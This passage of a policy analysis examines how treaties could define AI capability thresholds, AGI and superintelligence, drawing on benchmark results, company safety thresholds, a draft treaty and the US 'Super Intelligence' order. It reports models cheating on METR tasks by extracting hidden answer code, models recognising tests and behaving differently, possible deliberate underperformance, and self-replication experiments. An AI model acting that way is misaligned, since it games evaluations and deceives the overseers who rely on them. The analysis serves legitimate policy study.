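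*Safety standards*, a forum post that sets out a framework for AI regulation, calls such a rule a triggering condition and pairs it with an obligation. In its example, the developer of a system "capable of autonomous replication" must spend at least 5 per cent of the training cost on security audits before deploying it. This condition is difficult to apply because a capability shows only when someone tries to elicit it, and the result depends on how they try. A developer can, by contrast, calculate how many operations a training run took.

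### The elements of a capability clause

Suppose a treaty covered any model that can "carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help". Two honest governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualified, because the clause leaves open which attacks are serious, what tools the model may use and how often it has to succeed. The treaty or an annex has to settle at least these matters:

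| Element | What the text must fix | A possible choice for the cyber clause |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model has to do | Break into simulated company networks |
| Version | Which copy, with or without safeguards, and when | The developer's strongest version, safeguards off, every three months |
| Tools and effort | Software, time, money and number of attempts | The best tools on offer to staff or customers, and 48 hours per network |
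| Scoring rule | What counts as success | Any working route into the network |
| Pass mark | How much success brings the model under the treaty | Half of the networks |
| Tester | Who runs the test, and with what access | Teams from two different parties |
| Conflicts | Which result stands when tests disagree | The higher one, unless a review panel finds an error |

The choice of version matters because safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model performed somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. If the developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which this cost a few hundred dollars or less. They conclude that a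 safety evaluation of the original model does not apply to versions derived from it.

### Tasks and pass marks

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on another, ExploitGym. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 and 30.3 per cent. A treaty that covered models scoring at least 50 per cent would include both if it used ExploitBench and neither if it used ExploitGym. These are OpenAI's own figures, relayed by the software developer Simon Willison.

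Anthropic's biological tests show that results for a single model can conflict. The company gave Opus 4.8 four exercises related to known biological weapons and set a threshold for "notable" capability on each.

| Exercise | Mark for notable capability | Opus 4.8 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.77 | no |
| Second long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.89 | yes |
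| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.47 | yes |
| Getting DNA designs past suppliers' screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 | no |

The treaty would cover Opus 4.8 if the annex required a model to reach any one of these marks, but not if it required all four. On the first task, Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so a pass mark of 0.80 separates two models that performed almost equally. Anthropic weighs such scores along with other evidence, so a near miss need not be decisive, but in a treaty it could determine whether a company had any duties.

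### Tools and effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It gives an unusually clear example of how much test conditions matter, although it does not test for anything dangerous. One such condition is the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

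ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, designed its Standard harness to treat every company's models alike. Under this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

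Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do. On the Standard harness, it scored above 50 per cent at the three highest of six reasoning settings and below 40 per cent at the other three. On the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning switched off.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI was arguing that the official harness made its model look too weak. Under a treaty that restricted capable models, the company would have a reason to defend the harness with the lower score.

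ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. In a treaty about danger, the Provider Adapter result should count for more, since a serious attacker would use the best tools available. But rival governments can agree more easily on the Standard harness because no company designed it around its own model.

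Any report of a score under a treaty should also state the test conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9 per cent, which news outlets, including the technology site TNW, then compared with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

### Counting a model's cheating

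A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the length of task the model completes on half its attempts. The measure depends on what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

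| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

A treaty covering models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week, would exclude Sol under the measurement in the first row and include it under the other two. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that METR had already warned in May that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. A 40-hour threshold would therefore have had no working test. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may well be right, but it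 is an expert's judgement, and a government that disagreed could not settle the matter by repeating the measurement.

METR's usual rule on cheating suits a test of software engineering, because copying the answer does not show that a model can write the program. The rule could give the wrong result in a cyber treaty, because a model that breaks into its test environment to find the answers has demonstrated something close to the ability the treaty covers. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the annex would have to specify that wording too.

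### Testers who disagree or make mistakes

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Inspectors under a treaty would need the right to report a verdict to the other parties even when they could not reveal the evidence.

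Some wrong verdicts come from simple errors. In Anthropic's DNA exercise, the grading script recorded that Mythos Preview had failed to get past the screening for any of the ten pathogens, while the weaker Opus 4.8 had succeeded for seven. Anthropic thinks this happened mainly because the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took. Anthropic does not use this exercise to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A treaty that did would have covered the weaker model before the stronger one, and the stronger model's developer would have had no reason to contest the result.

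Honest testers can also reach opposite verdicts because they mean different things by the same words. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for self-replication. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and concluded the opposite, as Bello recounts. The Fudan team gave each model tools for operating a computer and asked whether it could produce a live, separate copy of itself without human help. Meta's model did so in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed self-replication as one of several risks, using a yellow line as an early warning and reserving the red line for risks serious enough to justify suspending development or deployment.

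Fudan therefore drew its red line at an ability, while the Shanghai laboratory drew its line at an intolerable risk. A model could cross Fudan's line by copying itself on a computer that researchers had prepared for it, yet remain far from the Shanghai laboratory's. A treaty that banned models "capable of self-replication" would let each government cite whichever study it preferred. The terms for different kinds of threshold also have no universally accepted definitions, as the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, drawing on a meeting of experts from AI, nuclear power and aviation.

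### What a low score shows

Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The International AI Safety Report, which Bello quotes, warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Testers may also fail to find the instructions or tools that would reveal a capability. OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations of Astra "a lower bound".

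A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence that a model can do the task, but a low score shows only that these testers did not get the model to do it. A capability clause will therefore tend to err by missing models it should cover, and a developer that wants to avoid the treaty can make this more likely by withholding useful tools from testers or training the model to do badly on the test.

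Scores can also be too high if a model saw the answers during training. For two of its biological tests, Anthropic used sequences that its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had never published. A treaty could similarly make the rules and the pass mark public but keep the test items secret.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological threshold

AI companies have more experience than governments in applying capability thresholds, because many have promised in their safety policies to take stronger precautions once a model reaches one. Most describe their thresholds largely in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

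Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons. According to Bello, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 met the threshold's wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May.

| Part of the threshold | Old wording | New wording | Effect of the change |
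|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | harder to meet |
| Who receives it | for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" | easier to meet |
| Scale of damage | "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse | easier to meet |

The first change probably matters most. A model that saves a specialist months of reading has helped significantly without replacing the specialist. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 may save even experts substantial time, though it says this about known weapons rather than new ones. It does not think Opus 4.8 has crossed the new threshold, since the stronger Mythos Preview did not. Mythos Preview fell short because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue.

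Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification and believes its earlier arguments hold under both versions. The old wording was vague enough that a reasonable person could think it didn't express what its author meant. CeSIA, a French non-profit quoted by Bello, draws a harsher conclusion: "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor."

A state that took Anthropic's position under a treaty would have a weaker case. It would have to argue from the treaty's object and purpose against the ordinary meaning of "significantly help", and it could not amend the text alone. But if no court could hear the dispute, the state might apply its preferred reading and get the same result as an amendment.

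### Annex XIII and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The EU's AI Act allows for capabilities that no single test captures. Besides the presumption based on compute, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

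- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

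The annex assigns no weights or pass marks, so the Commission can consider a new test without waiting for an amendment, and a developer cannot avoid designation by scoring just below a threshold. But nobody can be sure in advance which models the Commission will designate. A developer can ask for a reassessment, but must wait six months after the decision and give new reasons. This is acceptable within the EU, where companies can challenge the Commission in court. A treaty body with the same discretion would decide whether, for example, an American or Chinese company's leading model faces restrictions, and either government might refuse to give it that power.

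The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a political statement from September 2026, uses capability thresholds differently. It carries the names of 22 leaders, including the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

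The statement identifies no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that it is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. By 28 October it had supporters from 29 countries as well as the Commission, according to Bello. She objects that a threshold cannot trigger joint action if states have not defined it together and do not know when a model has crossed it. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article, urges India to help define "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle its meaning between themselves.

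Under the proposal, though, crossing the threshold would only trigger a meeting, and a false alarm would do little harm, so the threshold could be low and fairly rough. Deciding who may declare that a model has crossed it is harder. If the state where the developer is based has to agree, that state can prevent the meeting by disputing the test. The exact threshold matters much less if any member can call a meeting on credible evidence.

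### Making the clause workable

In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting for certainty. Drafters who accept this can limit the damage from a bad test in several ways.

Treaty drafters can use training compute to decide which developers must have their models tested, and test results to decide the duties that follow. Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers of access. A large training run can put a model in a higher tier, but a model with dangerous abilities belongs there even if its training run was small. They would give dangerous-capability tests the most weight in deciding which models belong in the top tier. To reach small models, a treaty could also require tests of any model trained largely on the outputs of one it already covers. This rule would cover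 System D, but it would be hard to enforce against a small firm using published data.

The parties can build in a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. If they considered a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous, they could set the threshold at 10 hours. All three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would then lead to the same result, although the confidence interval under METR's usual rule extends down to 5 hours. The lower threshold would also cover some models below the dangerous level, which states would accept more readily for a duty to report than for a ban.

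A standing body could choose the tests, replace outdated ones and decide between conflicting results. Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning models to tiers. Developers can assign tiers quickly but without independent verification, while thresholds in legislation carry more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, an independent body that certifies each assignment against published evaluations. For a treaty, the body's voting rule would matter as much as its expertise. If the United States and China could each veto a designation, each could block the designation of its own models whatever the test results.

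The treaty could also put the burden of proof on the developer. Toh and Jain would provisionally place a system one tier higher until its developer supplied evidence of safety. Developers would then gain nothing by refusing access or delaying a test. But no developer can prove that its model lacks an ability under every possible combination of instructions and tools. The treaty would therefore still need a test, and would have to define what evidence is enough, for example that two independent teams had tried for a month to elicit the ability with the safeguards off and failed.

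### The five test systems

A cyber threshold could use the choices in the first table, with the pass mark set at half the simulated networks. A biological threshold could use Anthropic's new wording, under which a model qualifies only if it can stand in for scarce specialists throughout the design and deployment of a weapon.

System A, the benefits calculator, meets neither the cyber threshold nor the biological one. System C, the strong general-purpose model, would probably meet the cyber threshold if the testers gave it good tools. It is less certain to meet the biological threshold, because cyber skill does not imply the scientific judgement that Mythos Preview lacked.

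System B, the biological design model, has no cyber skills. It also falls below the biological threshold, because it can propose a protein but cannot plan or carry out the rest of the work. A narrower test of sequence design might cover it. Anthropic regards passing such tests as an early sign of dangerous ability, necessary but not sufficient for it, so a treaty that used one would also cover many harmless research tools.

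B is more worrying as a tool for C. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predicted which changes to a harmless virus's protein shell would still let it form properly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.8 averaged 0.798 by reasoning alone and 0.831 with a specialised protein model. The gain was small, and the task was far simpler than designing a weapon. But if C crossed the biological threshold only with B's help, the treaty would have to specify whether it covered C, B or both. The treaty should probably cover C, which would do the planning, and restrict combining the two.

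The cyber threshold covers D if D scores above the pass mark, however little computation its training took. This is the clearest advantage of a capability definition over a compute threshold. Coverage is not guaranteed, because D only nearly matches C, and the pass mark could fall between them as it did between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A safety margin would make coverage more likely. The biological threshold would probably leave D out unless D had also learned biology from C's outputs.

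System E's developer has not released it, and only the developer can provide it for testing. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposes a test before deployment, which would come too late if the developer had already used E internally for a year. Earlier results for E's starting model would also be out of date after so much post-training. The cyber clause requires a retest every three months, which would cover E only if inspectors had another way to learn that it existed, such as finding chip-hours that the developer could not explain.

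## Whether AGI or superintelligence can be an operative term

A capability clause covers only the dangers its drafters think to test for. They could instead attach a duty or a ban to what they fear most, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, in research usage, means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Either word would work as an operative term only if two hostile governments could apply it to the same model and reach the same answer.

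### Four definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is clear enough for a book about the distant consequences of AI, but governments could dispute whether a particular model met the definition. A government defending its own model could always name a domain in which people were still ahead, or argue that the model's lead was not great. Its rival could answer that the domain was of no interest. They would agree that a benefits calculator is not superintelligent, and perhaps that a machine better than everyone at everything is, but a ban on superintelligence would already have failed if such a machine existed.

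OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify how to count "most", so government statistics on work may not settle whether a system qualifies. Suppose desk work made up 45 per cent of the world's working hours and 60 per cent of its wages, and a model outperformed people at all desk work but no physical work. The model would be AGI if governments counted wages, but not hours.

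*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Artificial superintelligence is a general system that outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at the emerging level. Two governments could use the scale to narrow a disagreement, for example by accepting that a model was competent and arguing only about whether it was expert. But they would first need a list of tasks and a sample of skilled people to compare the model with, and the paper leaves the choice of tests to later work.

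*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, comes closest to a definition inspectors could use. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its method is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognitive abilities that underlies many intelligence tests. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. An AI that scores 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

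Two governments that ran the same tests would probably get similar totals, but they could still disagree about what help to allow the model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a developer can hide a model's lack of memory by giving it a very long text to work from or a tool that searches documents. One government might count a saved file of notes as memory and the other might not, which could change the total by up to 10 points.

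A more basic problem for a treaty against large-scale harm is that this score measures resemblance to a person. A model that cannot hear loses 10 points but is no worse at breaking into computer networks. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 and fall short of AGI, although it might be extremely dangerous. System D could score poorly despite its cyber skills.

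### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses described earlier. Expansión, a business publication, ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, disputed that it was.

The published definitions help explain why people disagreed about a model whose scores they all knew. Skill at unfamiliar games is evidence of on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and counts for at most 10 points. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which the games do not measure. Nobody had to settle the disagreement, because no legal duty was known to depend on it. If a treaty had required developers to stop on reaching AGI, the United States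 could have cited Marcus in Astra's defence, and China could have cited the headline against it.

### A contract that used AGI as a trigger

Microsoft and OpenAI once made legal rights depend on AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under the early terms Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI an incentive to declare it and end Microsoft's rights to later technology.

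In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying the test would have required a forecast, because it concerned the capability to generate profits rather than profits already earned. It also had little to do with intelligence, since a modest system with a huge market could pass. A treaty could not use this test, because a military project could build a brilliant system and never sell anything.

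In October 2025 the companies replaced the board's decision with a procedure in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or say which definition they would use. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. The terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

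The companies amended the contract again in April 2026, and the terms they announced use fixed dates in place of AGI. OpenAI's payments run to 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technology's progress. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

These parties had advantages that rival states lack: a shared commercial interest, courts that could enforce the contract and the freedom to renegotiate in private. They still reduced the role of AGI in one revision and largely removed it in the next. States could copy the expert panel, although they would have to agree on its members and the definition it would apply. The dates would be harder to copy, because a limit on dangerous AI cannot sensibly begin or end on a date chosen years earlier, whereas a payment can stop in 2030 without anyone knowing how capable the technology is.

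### Superintelligence as the power to destroy humanity

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, bans superintelligence by name. Its introduction describes artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which resembles Bostrom's definition. Article II, the definition clause, instead defines it as any AI so far above human cognitive ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

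A definition based on whether a system could destroy humanity fits the treaty's purpose better, since it would cover a machine that could kill everyone even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. But an inspector could not apply it. Tests can show that a model is good at virology or deception, but nothing short of the model destroying humanity would prove conclusively that it could. The answer also depends on the world outside the model, since a system that could succeed against this year's vaccines and network defences might fail against next year's.

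Article II deals with this through an assumption. If AI development violates the limits in Article IV and the treaty's technical body has not explicitly authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft sets these limits:

| Limit | Amount | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold (Article IV) | 10^22 FLOP | The state must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
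| Strict Post-training Threshold (Article IV) | 10^23 FLOP | The treaty prohibits the post-training run |
| Strict Threshold (Article IV) | 10^24 FLOP | The treaty prohibits the training run |
| Covered chip cluster (Article V) | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared facility and open to monitoring |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so neither side had to decide whether a bomb was a "city buster".

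The legal force of the training rules comes almost entirely from their compute thresholds. Article IV would prohibit a training run of 2×10^24 FLOP even if the treaty never mentioned superintelligence. Without the thresholds, a state accused of violating Article I could reply that its unfinished model was nowhere near able to destroy humanity, and no one could prove otherwise.

The assumption matters most for enforcement. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor when there is credible evidence of activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Under the assumption, evidence of a large unauthorised training run is enough to establish the aim, so the state taking action needs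 no separate evidence of what its rival intended.

A mistake could therefore lead to war, and the wording leaves some room for mistakes. The assumption applies to violations of "the limits described in Article IV". A state that secretly ran 10^23 FLOP of pre-training would have broken the duty to report, but it is debatable whether it would have violated a limit, since runs of that size are allowed with approval. If it would not have, the assumption begins at 10^24 FLOP for new models; if it would have, the assumption begins at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in about a week. A secret chip cluster violates Article V rather than Article IV, so the assumption does not apply, and an accuser would still have to show what the chips were for.

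The draft also gives developers no way to rebut the assumption. The EU's AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above its threshold is not among the most advanced, whereas the draft requires developers to seek permission before training. The technical body may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its head considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes this. A company that trained a translation model with 2×10^24 FLOP without asking would be in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence. None of the models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025 could destroy humanity, yet Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that there were already between 50 and 100 of them.

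Article XII is also worded to cover states that never joined, but a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The parties could agree among themselves to assume the worst about a non-party's training run, but they would still have to justify an attack under the general law on self-defence, where that assumption would carry no special authority.

Article VIII does use the word as an operative term without a numerical threshold. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and gives examples such as better methods for training general-purpose systems and the design of more efficient AI chips. The technical body decides which research is merely controlled and which is prohibited. Medical diagnosis and other specific applications remain unrestricted if they do not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. Two governments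 could easily disagree about whether a new training algorithm makes such an advance, and the draft relies on the technical body to decide because it provides no way to measure this.

### The five test systems

The table assumes that the developers of B, C and D trained them after the agreement took effect and had no special authorisation.

| System | Could it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity? | Result under the training limits |
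|---|---|---|
| A, benefits calculator | No | Outside the limits, as it has no training run |
| B, biological design model | No, since it can do little but propose proteins | Allowed with prior report and approval |
| C, released general-purpose model | Probably not | Prohibited, at 200 times the Strict Threshold |
| D, distilled model | Probably not | Prohibited, at five times the Strict Threshold |
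| E, unreleased model | Unknown to outsiders | Prohibited if a post-training run exceeded 10^23 FLOP |

The definition of superintelligence probably covers none of the first four, but the limits prohibit both C and D. D falls below the thresholds in European and American law, and the draft covers it only because the draft's threshold is much lower. D's developer may have wanted only a cheap copy of C, but the treaty would treat the developer as trying to create superintelligence.

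B used exactly 10^24 FLOP, so it does not exceed the Strict Threshold. The developer of a slightly larger version could ask for an exemption for it, perhaps as medical technology, although the same ability might help someone design a dangerous protein. The technical body would have to judge B by what it can do.

Because the draft counts further training of an existing AI as post-training, the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to E, and its developer cannot argue that it is an old model outside the treaty. But the limit applies to each run separately, so ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would add up to nine times the limit without any of them exceeding it. Each run would need approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones, but only if the developer reported them.

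If C already existed when the agreement took effect, people could continue to use it. Scher and colleagues do not think it is feasible to stop people from using a model once its developer has published the parameters. The agreement would prohibit any post-training run on C that used more than a two-thousandth of C's original training compute.

### Super Intelligence as the official name for AI

The US government adopted "superintelligence" as a name for existing AI, although researchers were using the word for machines that may never exist. President Trump proposed the change at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, reports that he said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that he hoped the rest of the world would follow.

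A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

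Section 3 gives the new name the same functional definition, discussed earlier, that federal statute already gives "artificial intelligence", so a spam filter now legally counts as "Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, concludes that the order changes the terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. It warns that federal language may diverge from state laws, international technical standards and companies' own compliance rules.

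The order's first section justifies the change by stating that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the old name dates from a time when nobody envisaged them. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, also objects that "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation. The objection has some merit, since "artificial" can mean fake as well as man-made. Hindustan Times reports a less technical motive, to improve the public's opinion of AI. In a poll it cites, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

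The definition may not be permanent. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1" and to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal was public by the end of the month. On the day of the deadline, Trump complained online about a television journalist who had said "artificial intelligence". He wrote that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The Commission regulates what companies tell investors, so such a rule would most naturally apply to their filings. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's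 '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump had already promised in October to ban the term AI from "all relevant documents, and everything else".

A statutory definition needs an act of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and some of them use "superintelligence" in its older sense. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) describes companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a federal review process exists. The pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, so here too a compute threshold determines what developers must stop. The next Congress could consider both a proposal to make "superintelligence" the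 legal name for AI and a proposal to criminalize superintelligence.

### The name in international texts

The United States then tried to put its new term into documents that other governments had to approve. On 15 October Erin Browne, a US Treasury undersecretary, told Reuters that Washington was negotiating over a statement by the steering committee of the 191-member International Monetary Fund (IMF). CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster that carried the interview, also quotes an unnamed source who said American officials had suggested they would insist on the term. Browne would not say whether the United States would block the statement without it. She added that the United States, which held the presidency of the Group of 20 major economies (G20), wanted the change adopted internationally.

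Some other governments resisted. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said, "I will continue to call it artificial intelligence," as quoted in Financial Express' *IMF urges India, US, and China to build guardrails*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, joked about "the artist formerly known as AI", according to Cyprus Mail's *IMF chief warns AI risks could outweigh benefits* (2026).

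The committee chair's 17 October statement referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and used neither name. The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* reports that, according to the chair, all members had agreed to the wording. The United States had kept "artificial" out of the text, and the other members had kept out "super".

Arab News' *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*, an opinion article, counts five uses of the phrase and argues that it opens the door to regulation because it is broad and neutral. That probably overstates the phrase's effect. The statement was about economic prospects, and the uses that The Straits Times quotes concern the technology's benefits and its risks to financial stability. Governments could agree on a vague name because nobody had to decide whether a particular model was an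 advanced intelligence technology, but a treaty that limited such technologies would have to define them.

The United States and China did not settle on one name either. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement of 26 September called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it. Officials can hold talks under two names without much difficulty because both delegations know that the names refer to the same talks.

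### Whether the word can still mark a threshold

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new US name for AI an existing term of art. Under the US order, official usage now applies "superintelligence" to all AI, so in that usage the word cannot mark a threshold that some systems fall below. If a treaty required states to consult "before developing superintelligence", a US official following the order could say that his country had been developing it for decades, while a researcher would say that nobody had developed it yet.

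Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September has the same problem. He said his country rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He was rejecting international control of a possible future machine if he meant "superintelligence" in the research sense, but of every kind of AI if he meant it in the sense used in the order six days later. The quoted phrase fits either reading, though the rest of the speech supports the broader one.

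Under the Vienna Convention, the order would be evidence of one government's usage, but it would not by itself settle what "superintelligence" means in a treaty. That government would have to prove that the other parties had intended the same meaning. A reading that banned all AI would also be absurd enough to justify consulting the negotiating records. But there may be no court to hear the argument, and the longer the American usage lasts, the stronger the case that it is an ordinary meaning of the term.

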